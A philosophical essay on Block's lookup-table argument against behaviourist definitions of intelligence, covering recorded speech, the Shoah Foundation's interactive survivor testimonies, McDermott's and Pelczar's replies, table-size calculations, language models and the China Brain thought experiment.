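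This exposes a weakness in Block's case. If the machine gets no credit because other people composed its lines, the reason for denying it credit is a fact about what those people did. We could discover that fact by visiting the programmers' office, without looking inside the machine. Similarly, a spectator who could see both boards would catch Jones without knowing anything about his psychology.

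But the suitor is an easier case for a behaviourist than the machine is. If the friend in the bushes loses his voice, the suitor has nothing to say, so he lacks the capacity for witty replies. If he has instead memorised a verse for everything the woman could possibly say tonight, he does have the capacity, and nothing he does or would do tonight distinguishes him from a poet. If we still want to say that he is reciting, we have to mention how he learned the verses or how he retrieves them, and the behaviourist definition that Block attacked allows neither.

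Ben-Yami could use "behaviour" in a wider sense that includes where a speaker's lines came from. The machine's behaviour might well be unintelligent in this sense. But adopting that wider sense would concede much of what Block wanted to show, since he concludes that our notion of intelligent behaviour is partly about its causes.

The wider sense doesn't help with a machine that came about by accident, because that machine is not reciting anybody's lines. Ben-Yami might deny that its output is language at all. Still, if we agree that it is as dim as the original, the crude search seems a better explanation than the lack of an author. I therefore think

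 that the objection does not save the definition Block attacked, although it does show that his talk of echoes and his talk of elementary processing are separate arguments, and that only the second is about the machine's insides.

Recordings go out of date, and this is the one fault that shows in their behaviour. A tape from last year contains no good answer to a question about this week's news. Block replies that intelligent people can be ignorant of the news too. The programmers could play somebody like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard nothing for twenty-five years, or they could keep updating the tape. This reply is enough for his purposes, but it leaves open what someone's recorded words mean when we hear them much later.

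### "I am not here now"

Sidelle (1991), in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, starts from a rule that nearly all philosophers of language accept, that "I" refers to the person making an utterance, "here" to its place, and "now" to its time. It seems to follow that "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, and that "I am not here now" is false. Yet people record "I am not here now" on their answering machines, and callers learn from it that nobody is home.

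Sidelle's solution is that a woman who records such a message defers her utterance, arranging to make it when the machine answers a call. Similarly, someone who puts a bomb on a plane destroys the plane when the bomb explodes, even if he is thousands of miles away by then. The woman makes her utterance when the message plays, and it is true because she is out. Sidelle doesn't insist that she uttered nothing while recording, but he suggests that it may be better not to call that an assertion.

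"Here" does not always refer to where the person was when she wrote or recorded the words, either. Sidelle points out that someone can write "I'm not here now" at the office and leave the note on the kitchen table at home. When he moved house, he did not need to change the message on his answering machine.

Other papers explain the message differently. *Indexicals and utterance production* (2010) distinguishes the speaker, the production of the sentence, and the mechanism she chooses for communicating it. According to *Shifty Characters*, the rules for words like "here" and "now" shift when someone uses them in a recording. Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, argues that the caller learns the truth through a kind of make-believe in which the woman is speaking at the other end of the line, and that this truth is not part of what the words literally mean.

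These accounts disagree about when and how the woman tells callers that she is out, but they can agree about when she believes it. Suppose she dies on her way to the shops and a friend rings an hour later. Sidelle could say that she tells the friend she is out, just as a bomber who dies before the explosion still destroys the plane. But she believes nothing when the friend rings. The message expresses the belief she had when she set the machine, that she would be out whenever it played.

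Sidelle also considers someone at home who runs for the phone but reaches it too late to stop the message. He thinks she has not lied but has done something more like misspeaking. Whether the message is true depends on where she is when it plays, but her honesty seems to depend on what she meant it for. If she sits by the phone and lets the machine answer because she doesn't want to talk to her brother, she is deceiving him. She is then using the message to do what she wants now, even if she recorded it months ago. She could pick up the phone or switch the machine off, so what her brother hears depends on her present wishes, as a robot's words depend on its operator's wishes.

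### Recorded interviews with Holocaust survivors

The USC Shoah Foundation, which collects testimony from Holocaust survivors and other witnesses, uses recordings to let people question a survivor who is not there. A visitor asks a question aloud, and a program answers with a video clip from a long interview, without generating any sentences of its own. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, reports that over a dozen museums use these interviews.

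The first full system used recordings of Pinchas Gutter, who was born in Łódź in 1932 and survived the Majdanek concentration camp. Artstein, Leuski and colleagues recorded him for five days in March 2014 and cut the interviews into 1,420 clips (*How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?*, 2015). Gutter is not an actor and could not deliver prepared statements naturally, so he answered an interviewer's questions.

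The team tested the clips before they had a program to select them. About 120 people talked to Gutter's image on a screen while hidden operators listened and chose suitable clips. The clips contained a direct answer to at least 58% of what people said. In August the team recorded Gutter for two more days to fill the gaps. Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *New Dimensions in Testimony*, report that the final collection of over 1,700 clips could answer 95% of visitors' questions. The USC Shoah Foundation (2020) wrote that its interviews generally include up to 2,000 questions each, but gave a figure of about 1,000 in another account.

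The hidden operators did part of a remote operator's job. They understood each question and judged which clip would answer it, but the memories and opinions in the clips were Gutter's. In the finished system, a program replaces the operators.

*Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) explains how the program works. Speech-recognition software turns the question into text. A second piece of software, trained on questions that people have linked to suitable clips, predicts which words a good answer would contain and ranks the clips by how well they match. If the best clip scores below a threshold, the machine plays a clip of Gutter asking the visitor to repeat the question. If it keeps failing to find an answer, it plays clips of him saying that he doesn't know, then that he can't answer, and then suggesting another topic. After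 a fifth failure, it plays one of his stories. It also avoids clips it has played in the last four turns if another clip scores well enough.

They tested the matching on 400 questions, with 1,726 clips to choose from. At a threshold where the machine gave no direct answer to 20% of the questions, it played an unsuitable clip for 16% and a suitable one for almost two thirds. A stricter threshold raised the share without a direct answer to 30% and reduced unsuitable clips to 10 or 11%, but it also reduced suitable ones to just under 60%. These figures slightly overstate the machine's performance, because the test included only questions for which the collection contained a suitable clip. The raters also accepted clips that addressed a question indirectly or contained irrelevant material.

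### What the program adds by choosing

The Foundation promises not to edit or censor what its interviewees say, and Gutter's clips keep the long pauses in which he gathers his thoughts. Each clip is therefore good evidence of what he thought when he recorded it. But when the machine plays a clip after a question, Gutter also seems to mean it as an answer to that question, which he has never heard.

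This matters most for short answers. Some clips from the first recording lasted less than a second and contained only a word such as "yes" or "no". If a visitor asks whether Gutter has forgiven the guards, and the program plays a "yes" that he said when the interviewer asked if he was comfortable, the visitor will think Gutter has expressed forgiveness. Gutter meant the word sincerely, but the program's choice of clip determined what he seemed to be saying. Longer answers are safer because they often include the question, so their meaning depends less on what the visitor asked. In one clip, Gutter begins by repeating "Did I ever meet Hitler?" and then explains why a little Jewish boy in Poland had no chance of doing so.

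In Block's machine, somebody approved every reply for the exact conversation in which it appears. In the museum, nobody may ever have considered a visitor's question together with the clip that follows it. People deserve part of the credit for a good match, since they linked nearly 7,000 practice questions to clips, and the Foundation's staff still review the logs and correct the links. But the program can also find a suitable clip for a question whose wording is new, which is more than a jukebox does. Even so, a functionalist would say that nothing in the program plays the role of a memory of the war or a wish to tell people about it.

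According to Traum and colleagues, visitors to an older exhibit at Richard Nixon's presidential library, in the late 1980s, chose one of over 280 questions on a screen and watched a video of Nixon answering it. People had matched every question to its answer in advance, so the software deserved no credit when an answer fitted.

The program's part in Gutter's answers is easiest to see when it makes a mistake. During a trial at a museum in Illinois, someone greeted him and asked how he was. The speech software transcribed this as "Las Vegas how are you", and the machine played a clip of Gutter asking for the question again, though he had not misheard anything. The team had found such clips hard to get in ordinary conversation, so they elicited some deliberately, for instance by telling him not to answer a question directly. If Gutter understood that the clips were for future visitors, his request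 resembles an answering machine message, because he arranged to ask people to repeat themselves whenever the system needed it.

A moment later, someone asked whether Gutter could hear them, and the machine played "I can see you and I can hear you." He presumably said this to an interviewer, whose reflection he could see in a mirror in front of the cameras. It was true in the studio, but nobody in the museum had the experience the words seemed to report, since Gutter could not see the visitors and the software was only matching text.

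Asked about Gutter's age, the machine answered that he was born in 1932, that "we are now in two thousand and fourteen", and that the visitor could do the sum. "Now" here means the time of the recording, as it would in an old letter, rather than the time of the call, as it would on an answering machine, so a visitor who does the sum in a later year will get the wrong age. Artstein and colleagues accept that future visitors will have to understand such answers as belonging to a particular time. The team recorded Gutter saying that he lives in Toronto because four people had asked his image "Where do you live now?" in exactly those words, and the clip will keep giving that answer even if he moves.

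Feelings and opinions can last much longer than an address. When someone asked what Gutter would do if he met Hitler, the machine played a clip of him answering with a Yiddish curse that he translates as "go and bury yourself". He probably still feels that contempt, but the machine would play the same clip if he didn't. It expresses the contempt he felt in the studio, and it reflects his feelings today only if they have not changed.

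In a newer exhibit, a program would choose between people as well as between clips. *Long After Surviving the Nazis, They Use A.I. to Remind the World* describes plans for a display at the Jewish Heritage museum in New York where several survivors could answer the same question. If the software plays their clips one after another, the survivors may seem to agree with or correct each other. Each survivor would have meant what he or she said, but perhaps none of them intended the agreement or correction.

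## Could the stored table itself have a mind?

Most people who hear about Block's lookup-table machine agree with him that it has no mind, on the grounds that its programmers thought of the replies and the machine only searches for them. But a machine could in principle have such a table without any programmers having thought of the replies, and on some theories of mind, how a machine finds its replies doesn't affect whether it has a mind. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, makes the first point in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). Pelczar argues for the second, and goes much further.

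### A table that nobody wrote

One of McDermott's three rules for imagining the machine is that the table must be complete, with no labour-saving tricks. Suppose a judge gives his name as Pradeep and warns the machine that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep and every other name. Programmers would be tempted to write one set of replies for all names and have the machine store the name until it needs it. But a machine that does this is doing something like remembering. If the programmers add enough devices of this kind, they are doing ordinary research in artificial intelligence, and the result is no longer obviously stupid.

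Another rule is that no sentient beings may have produced the table by acting out the replies. McDermott begins with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live, typing to the judge. He then imagines a vast troupe of actors, each of whom records in advance Bertha's reply to one remark the judge might type next. When the judge types, the system plays the matching recording and the actors start on the next turn. McDermott then has them work two turns ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole tree before the conversation starts. In the early cases the judge is plainly talking to actors with a short delay, and McDermott thinks no length of delay could mark the point where this stops being true. He quotes the philosopher Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that if a programmer wrote the computer's answers, a judge who has to identify the human being will be right whichever respondent he picks.

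This seems hasty. The share of the actors' work that depends on what the judge has already typed falls gradually, from most of it in the early cases to none in the last. In that last case, Block's reason for saying that the machine responds, and not the programmers, applies in full. The rule is still useful, because if actors thought of every reply, it is hard to tell whether the machine contributes anything.

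The remaining rule is that we must leave open the possibility that a computer program could model everything about a human mind except, perhaps, conscious experience. Much of cognitive science assumes this is possible. Anyone who rejects that assumption already thinks no program has a mind, and so does not need the lookup-table machine to prove it.

### Turning a program into a table

Suppose engineers have a program that models Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, uses its stored beliefs to work out a reply, updates those beliefs and waits for the next remark. McDermott shows how a computer could automatically turn this program into a table.

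Compilers, which translate programs into a form that a computer can run, often speed up a program by doing some of its calculations in advance. This works only when the values are known, and normally nobody knows what a judge will type. But a judge can type only a finite number of things, so a compiler with unlimited time and memory could make a separate copy of the program for each possible first remark. The remark is fixed within each copy, so the compiler can compute Bertha's reply, store it, and delete the code that produced it. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and so on until the hour is used up. If the program uses random numbers, the compiler picks those in advance too.

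The rewritten program does not need the original program's memory. Suppose the judge can only say "I'm Ann" or "I'm Bob", and then ask "What's my name?" The original program stores the name and retrieves it. The rewritten program has two branches, one ending in the reply "Ann" and the other in "Bob". It doesn't store the name, because the judge's first remark has already selected the branch. In the full version, the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, appears in replies on a huge number of branches, and the compiler can discard the stored belief that she is married to him. The table must also reproduce Bertha's pauses. She would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each reply includes a list of times for typing its characters.

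McDermott asks at what point in this process the program stops being intelligent. Its abilities are the same after every step, and no step looks like the one at which a mind would disappear. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had. He does not claim that all tables have minds, since almost all possible tables produce gibberish. But a table that could pass for a person for an hour might be a rewritten version of a program that thinks, and the fact that it is a table doesn't rule this out.

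McDermott suspects that we look down on the table because we imagine a clerk searching it. He quotes Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that it is wrong to compare a person with the part of the machine that does the searching. The model of Bertha can be in a state that amounts to remembering three arithmetic questions, but never in one that amounts to remembering looking up the answers. Likewise, people don't remember sending signals from one part of the brain to another.

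### What the rewriting removes

Each step keeps the program's replies the same, as a compiler is meant to, but need not preserve how the program arrives at them. Block claims that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so he can agree that no step changes what the program can do and still hold that the steps together destroy its intelligence. The lack of a sharp boundary is a weak objection to this, since a man can go bald by losing one hair at a time.

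Most functionalists can also point to a single inner state that the rewritten program lacks. In the small program, that state was the stored name. The judge's remark caused it, and in a richer program it could have combined with other beliefs to produce any number of replies. The rewritten program has only a position in the table. McDermott accepts that by the end of the process any fact about what the program believes is just a fact about what it would type. He thinks this is harmless, since behaviourist definitions usually failed because the list of relevant dispositions was endless, and the list for an hour of typing is finite. But a finite list does not show that having a belief consists in having the dispositions on it.

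The origin of the replies raises another difficulty. Once the compiler has fixed a remark and a set of beliefs, the general way to find out what Bertha would say is to run the program on them. By the time the table is complete, the compiler has taken her through every conversation she could have. If running the program amounts to thinking, as McDermott's argument requires, the table records a vast amount of thinking that finished before the judge arrived. It then looks very much like the troupe's recordings, which his own rule excludes. He calls the rewriting steps mindless, and perhaps they are, but the program they run is not supposed to be. He could answer that the thoughts were at least Bertha's own and not an actor's. The table would then be like the video clips of Pinchas Gutter, which express what he thought but do no thinking themselves.

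Block briefly considered a table of this kind in 1981. He allowed that the programmers might use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to decide what she would say, but thought this changed nothing essential. He might not grant that the original program thinks either. He describes a computer that makes a robot behave exactly as you would by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. When you do philosophy, he says, the computer is only calculating particle paths to mimic you. He more tentatively doubts the intelligence of a computer that deduces your behaviour from a description of your psychology. In a note he explains that such a machine is unintelligent if the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. A model of Bertha might have such relations, but rewriting it as a table would remove them.

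### Pelczar's spreadsheets

Pelczar is an input-output functionalist, so he does not need the table to have a special history. His example begins like Dennett's story, with a body linked by radio to its own brain in a vat. He then replaces the brain with a computer that runs an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. Each sheet has three columns. The first lists possible states of the body's sense organs, the second gives the muscles' response, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. If rain lands on the face, the computer finds the matching row, sends signals that move the hand towards an umbrella, and opens another sheet. With only one sheet, the body would always react to the same sensations in the same way and could never learn. If the workbook has enough sheets, the body behaves in every situation just as it would have with its original brain.

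Pelczar holds that this creature has the same beliefs and desires as the original person. His causal argument starts from the everyday idea that beliefs typically cause, directly, the behaviour we treat as evidence of belief. He adds that the features of the brain mainly responsible for this behaviour are its input-output properties, meaning how the activity of its output neurons depends on earlier activity in its input neurons. If both claims are true, our beliefs are input-output properties, and the workbook has them too.

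Pelczar calls the second claim uncontroversial, but it is the one that other functionalists should question. Different wiring with the same input-output properties would make the body behave in the same way, but it does not follow that those properties cause the behavior. A gas flame and an electric element can both boil a kettle, but when the flame boils it, the cause is the flame, not a more general property that it shares with the element. When a woman sees rain and takes her umbrella, saying that her brain turns such sights into such movements does little more than describe what she did. The states in between explain why her brain does this, and they are at least as good candidates for her beliefs as the input-output properties are.

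Pelczar argues from evolution that brains evolved to think, much as lungs evolved to breathe. Natural selection favours one brain over another mainly because of what it gets the body to do, and it favours a wiring scheme mainly because of the input-output properties it supports. Natural selection also selected for intelligence, memory and planning, so Pelczar identifies these with input-output properties. He admits that this is not conclusive, because an opponent can identify thinking with the wiring that makes the useful behaviour possible. A comparison with digestion suggests that the opponent has a point. Natural selection favours a gut for the nutrients it delivers, but a device that threw away each meal and released the right nutrients from a tank would keep the animal just as well fed without digesting anything.

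One attraction of Pelczar's view is that it avoids a kind of chauvinism, but Block's view avoids it too. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* points out that if we require too much inner similarity to ourselves, we might have to deny minds to creatures whose inner processors are better than ours. Block calls Martians intelligent even though they process information quite differently from us. His only complaint about the lookup-table machine is that it does so little processing.

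### Does it matter that the answers are already there?

Pelczar argues largely by replying to people who think the machine lacks something specific. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, whom he quotes, say that the machine's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones, because everything is written down in advance and only the active place in the table changes. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open now does depend on which sheets were open before and on what has happened to the body since. He also argues that you would still have a mind if a demon had written down every possible state of your brain before you were born. He then imagines that your brain cannot bring about its own next state, so at each moment the demon consults his notebook and puts it into the right one. Many early modern philosophers believed that God does something like this for everything in the world.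 They may have been wrong, but their theory did not imply that nobody has beliefs.

The example shows that a mind could survive having its states written down beforehand. But the demon takes your brain through all the states it would ordinarily go through, including whatever states make up your memories and inferences, while the computer only opens one sheet of the workbook after another. Most functionalists worry that the workbook lacks these inner states, which your brain still has in the demon example.

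A similar problem affects Pelczar's account of reasoning. If you hear a rooster and infer that the sun is about to rise, your belief about the sun depends on your belief about the rooster. Pelczar says the same dependence holds in the workbook, since hearing the rooster opens a sheet on which the body is disposed to say that dawn is near. But on that sheet, the rows for "Is the rooster crowing?" and "Is it nearly dawn?" are separate, and someone could edit one without affecting the other. The two answers agree because whoever composed the sheets made them agree. Pelczar suggests that inferring might just be a matter of reliably having the conclusion whenever one has the premises, and the workbook could meet that condition. But asking whether this is inference or a record of it is nearly the same as asking whether the table has a mind.

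Pelczar's argument is stronger when he challenges opponents to explain how an inner state could count as a belief if it had no effect on anything. He imagines a part of your brain that is in one state when you believe something and in another when you disbelieve it. A surgeon switches it from one state to the other and simultaneously rewires its connections, so that the rest of your brain carries on exactly as before. Pelczar says that your belief has not changed. He compares the switched part to a stick used to spin a magnet. Turning the stick produces an electrical field while the magnet is attached, but not after it has come loose. Even if he is right about these cases, a belief may require both a suitable inner state and suitable effects, and the workbook has only the effects.

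### Would the spreadsheets feel anything?

Pelczar argues separately for his weaker claim about conscious experience, adapting an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Pelczar imagines Blocky, a person with an ordinary brain except that a workbook does the job of his visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. The workbook sends the rest of Blocky's brain exactly the signals that your visual cortex would send. An experimenter can swap the two with a switch, so that Blocky gets your cortex and you get his workbook.

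If the workbook produced no visual experience, or experience with the colours reversed, flipping the switch back and forth would make Blocky's visual experience vanish and return, or make red things look green and then red again. But the rest of his brain would get the same signals throughout, so he would go on believing that the view had not changed. Pelczar thinks the laws of nature do not allow a sane and sober person to be so wrong about dramatic changes in his own experience, so the swap must leave Blocky's experience as it was. Since Blocky with your cortex is physically just like you, his experience with the workbook must have been like yours too. Pelczar says that similar reasoning covers the other senses, and concludes that a creature run entirely by a workbook would have experiences indistinguishable from an ordinary person's.

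The claims about Blocky are harder to reject than the conclusion drawn from them. A functionalist who thinks wiring matters can agree that Blocky's beliefs stay the same, because the parts of his brain that presumably hold them are still made of neurons and still work normally. If engineers replace those parts too, there is no longer anyone who uncontroversially has beliefs about how things look. The argument can then continue only if the workbook has beliefs, which is what the causal and evolutionary arguments were supposed to prove. Anyone who rejected those arguments can therefore accept much of the Blocky case and still deny that the complete workbook sees anything.

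Block, McDermott and Pelczar would disagree about three machines with identical tables. Actors composed one table, a compiler derived another from a program that thinks, and the third came about by accident. Block denies that any of them is intelligent, because all three merely search. Pelczar also has to treat them alike, and he gives all three a mind if they have the input-output properties of a human brain. McDermott bars the actors' table from the test and says that the compiler's table has whatever mental states the program had. He allows a table to come about by accident, and thinks we could not dismiss the possibility that it too is equivalent to a thinking program. But if we can't dismiss that possibility for the accidental table, it is hard to see why we should dismiss it for the actors' table, which differs only in its past.

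### How big the table would be

Block puts the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10^1500. He starts with the psychologist George Miller's estimate of about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences and assumes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10^15 choices for each one. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

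A tree with a single reply at each point is much smaller, but still too large to store. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, only those fifty can vary, and the tree ends in about 10^750 branches.

Block also suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified version of the language with a vocabulary of 850 words. A very short conversation of twenty remarks, each ten words long, contains 200 words, so there are 850^200, or about 7.65 × 10^585, possible sequences. Most of these are nonsense, but a judge is free to type nonsense. If we again store only one reply to each thing the judge could say, we need to count only the sequences of the 100 words in his ten remarks, but there are still 850^100, or about 8.7 × 10^292, of them. If every particle in the observable universe could store one branch, the table would cover only the judge's first 27 words.

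McDermott lets the judge use more words. He limits each remark to 500 characters, drawn mainly from the 10,000 most common English words, and gets about 3.3 × 10^367 possibilities for a single remark. By comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is far smaller than any particle). With fifty exchanges, the number of branches is about (10^367)^50, or 10^18,350. (McDermott gives 10^17,500, but 50 times 367 is 18,350.) Recording which branch the conversation has followed takes only about 61,000 binary digits, or less than 8 kilobytes, and the rest of the space is used to store the replies for all the other branches.

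### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block thinks these numbers do not affect his argument, since he is attacking a definition and needs only a logically possible counterexample. He adds that the machine may not even conflict with the laws of physics, since matter might be infinitely divisible in some region of the universe, where the tapes would fit inside a head. If physics does rule the machine out, Block argues, it does so by limiting how much information fits into a given space and how fast it can travel, and those limits have nothing to do with psychology. If gravity had obeyed a different law, for example, people might still have thought in the same way.

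Block suggests that a modified machine might be feasible. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with fewer branches and a set of tricks. McDermott objects that nobody has ever described tricks that would greatly reduce the number of branches, short of solving the hard problems of how people understand language and keep track of a topic. A machine that solved those problems would no longer be obviously unintelligent.

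Block's main reply works only against someone who offers a definition of thought. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, in a 2009 passage that McDermott quotes, argue that Turing was not offering one. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. If a lookup-table machine cannot exist in the actual world, it is not a counterexample to that claim. McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining thought, but says he cannot see what difference the other possible worlds make.

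An imaginary machine that answers from a complete table can refute a definition of mind even if it is physically impossible to build. But a visitor who wonders whether the robot at the reception desk has a mind can rule out a complete table if it is physically impossible. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2015) calculates that the capacity of space and time to store and transmit information limits any memorising machine to a test of a few seconds at most. He says that he assumes only the laws of physics. If his calculation is right, even a short chat is good evidence that the robot is doing something other than searching a complete table, though it does not show what.

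Some people have tried to build the point about size into the definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and the table does nothing to avoid them. Block replies that a behaviourist who adds this condition has conceded that inner processing matters. He also thinks the condition is too weak if intelligent systems need only postpone exponential growth for long enough, because a version of his machine might then qualify, and too strong if they must avoid it altogether, because we might not qualify ourselves. Pelczar rejects the condition because, although wasting energy is a fault in a brain, we would not stop thinking if the laws of nature changed so that our brains used far more of it. This is a good reply about energy, but it does not answer Block's complaint that the machine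 does too little with what it stores.

### Is a language model a table?

A language model, the kind of program behind most current chatbots, is a neural network that takes in the text of a conversation so far and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It adds one piece, takes in the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is finished. Such a program can't literally be a lookup table, though people sometimes call it a glorified one, because it has no room to store a reply to every possible remark. It has to compute replies to remarks that nobody stored. There are about 2 × 10^29 ways to fill a ten-word opening remark from an 850-word vocabulary. A model with a trillion (10^12) adjustable numbers would have one number for every 200 quadrillion possible openings, even before the judge typed a second remark.

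In another sense, every language model is equivalent to a table. If engineers freeze a model's weights, limit the length of the conversation and fix any random choices in advance, the user's messages fully determine its replies. McDermott's compiler could then turn the model into a tree of stored replies. We learn very little from this about whether the model thinks, since the compiler could do the same to a perfect model of Aunt Bertha. On Pelczar's view, a model and the table made from it must have the same mental states, if they have any. On Block's view, the model might be intelligent although the table is not, and we can find out only by examining how the model produces its answers.

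If a machine has to save space, that may be a reason to expect something interesting in what it stores. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a machine should have to pass Turing's test with a program of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. Jens Kipper, whose view Pelczar discusses, holds that a system's intelligence is proportional to how far it relies on compression. Pelczar objects that compression only saves resources, and that a mind with unlimited resources could do without it. He may be right that compression is not part of intelligence, but it can still be evidence of it. A student who has memorised the answer to every sum in the textbook can't use those answers to work out a new sum, but one who can remember only a few rules and gets a new sum right has probably learned how to add. A model that answers new questions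 well is somewhat like the second student, although the rules it has learned may be nothing like ours.

Language models can also reproduce some passages from their training text word for word, particularly passages that appeared in it many times. If a language model runs the robot at the reception desk and it tells a visitor a famous limerick, the wit is the poet's, just as a stored pun belongs to the programmer who thought of it. The same model might then explain why the limerick would be unkind to a guest with a limp, which no author had ever considered. So one has to ask how the model produced a particular answer, because it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is a Blockhead. Many answers will be partly recited and partly new.

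A basic language model most resembles a lookup table in how it handles memory. Like Block's machine, it keeps track of a conversation by going back to everything said so far each time it computes the next piece of text, while the numbers it acquired in training don't change. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's complaint that the lookup-table machine is static, with only its current position changing, therefore has some force against the model, though less than against the table. The model's earlier remarks affect its later ones through a long calculation that combines them with everything else in the text, and nobody wrote down the result beforehand.

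Someone who thinks a language model has no mind therefore needs a better reason than its resemblance to a table. Block has suggested one, at least for sentience. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, Block responded, according to Pelczar, that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to think this unimportant. This requirement is much stronger than the one he used against his own machine.

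Pelczar's view is far more generous, but it does not automatically imply that existing models have minds. He compares machines with human brains, and a program that only receives and produces text has very different inputs and outputs from a brain that runs a body. He does not think we can yet judge that current language models have beliefs. But if a future model controlled a robot and matched your brain's responses to everything its senses could detect, he would say, without looking inside, that the robot had a mind just like yours.

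## Can a machine run by people have a mind that none of them has?

The player hidden in the Turk knew how to play chess, but a machine's operator need not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess in 1948, a program in plain English that a person could carry out without knowing the rules of the game, or even that there was a game. If someone had followed such a program inside the Turk, it would still have played chess of a sort, though nobody inside would have been thinking about chess.

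A rule-following operator produces a machine's outputs by carrying out instructions and does not decide what to say or do. A remote operator who chooses her answers can express her own beliefs through them. But if the people who run a machine only follow instructions, the beliefs it seems to express are not theirs. Those beliefs may belong to whoever wrote the instructions, to the machine as a whole, or to nobody.

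Several writers have imagined a crowd doing a machine's work. In a 1961 Russian short story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours. Each does small calculations on numbers from a neighbour and passes on the results. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese. In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a giant robot in which office staff linked by telephone carry out whatever functions a functionalist theory identifies with pain. If the theory is true, the robot is in pain even if none of its staff are.

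### A nation that runs a body

The best-known example comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which begins with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has two states. In the first state, a dime gets a Coke and changes nothing else, while a nickel gets nothing but puts the machine into the second state. In the second state, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first state. Anything that follows these four rules, which make up the machine's table, has the same organisation, whatever its parts are. Four people could do the job, one for each rule, and none of them would have to keep count of the money. For example, the person in charge of nickels in the second state would wait until a sign showed "2" and a light for nickels came on, then release a can and change the sign to "1".

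Nobody thinks that a Coke machine wants coins. But Block supposes that a vastly larger table describes you, with impulses from your sense organs as inputs and impulses to your muscles as outputs. He imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men, each responsible for one square of the table. If the card on the wall shows a G and light 17 comes on, the man responsible for that square presses button 191 and changes the card to an M. Each man may rarely have to act. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, whom he puts at a billion, and has them act as the body's brain for an hour. Each has a two-way radio linked to other citizens and to the artificial body, and satellites display the current letter where everyone can see it.

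An hour is long enough because a system's organisation depends on what it would do given any possible next input, not on how much it actually does. The citizens would presumably be far slower than neurons, but Block doesn't think this matters either. If we met creatures so slow that we could follow their conversations only in time-lapse films, we would not conclude that they had no thoughts. He also specifies that only activity in the artificial body's nerves counts as input, so a citizen's toothache is no more an input to the system than a piece of tape jammed into a computer is an input to its program.

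Suppose a suitcase hits your shoulder and your shoulder hurts. On the simple form of functionalism Block discusses, your pain is one of the states in the table. If a blow to the artificial body puts the corresponding letter on the satellites, the nation is in that state too, so there must be a pain, although no citizen feels one. If the body says "My shoulder aches", its words express the pain of the whole system. Block thinks there is reason to doubt that the system has any mental states, and especially that there is anything it is like to be the system. If there isn't, pain cannot be the same thing as the state in the table, because the nation is in that state without being in pain.

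### How much weight the doubt can bear

In Block's version, a single letter stands for everything on your mind, much as a single open sheet does in Pelczar's spreadsheet-controlled body. A functionalist could object that such a system has no separate belief and ache that could together cause an action. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's version avoids this problem. Each citizen does the job of one neuron, ringing certain phone numbers when calls come in from certain others. The network then has a counterpart of every inner state that a brain has because of how its neurons affect each other.

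Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think we are reluctant to credit this network with beliefs and desires because it is too spread out for us to see it as one thing. A clever microbe travelling through a human brain would see widely separated objects sending simple signals back and forth, and might insist that nothing there could be intelligent. This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to the nation, but not to think that the nation has a mind, since the microbe would say the same about a large group of people who really were just telephoning each other.

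Block admits that intuition is a poor guide here, since a lump of "quivering gray stuff" seems no more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. He replies that we know we have both brains and experiences, so we know that brains can produce experiences, but we don't know that nations can. He adds that the system's designers built it to imitate us, and that this best explains its screams and winces.

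This point about imitation weakens the system's screams as evidence of pain, but it does not show that the pain is missing. Engineers design artificial hearts to imitate natural ones, and artificial hearts really do pump blood. Whether a copy of a mind can be a mind depends on which features of the original matter, and a functionalist will say that the nation has copied those features. On this view, the real evidence of pain is the nation's organisation, and the screams are only a consequence of it.

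One objection is that the nation cannot have a mind because its members already have minds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, wanted to stop his theory from treating a swarm of bees as a single creature that feels pain. He stipulated that nothing that can feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation pain requires. Block points out that a ban on all sentient parts would exclude pregnant women. He suggests a narrower rule, which excludes only systems whose sentient parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation, and then refutes that too.

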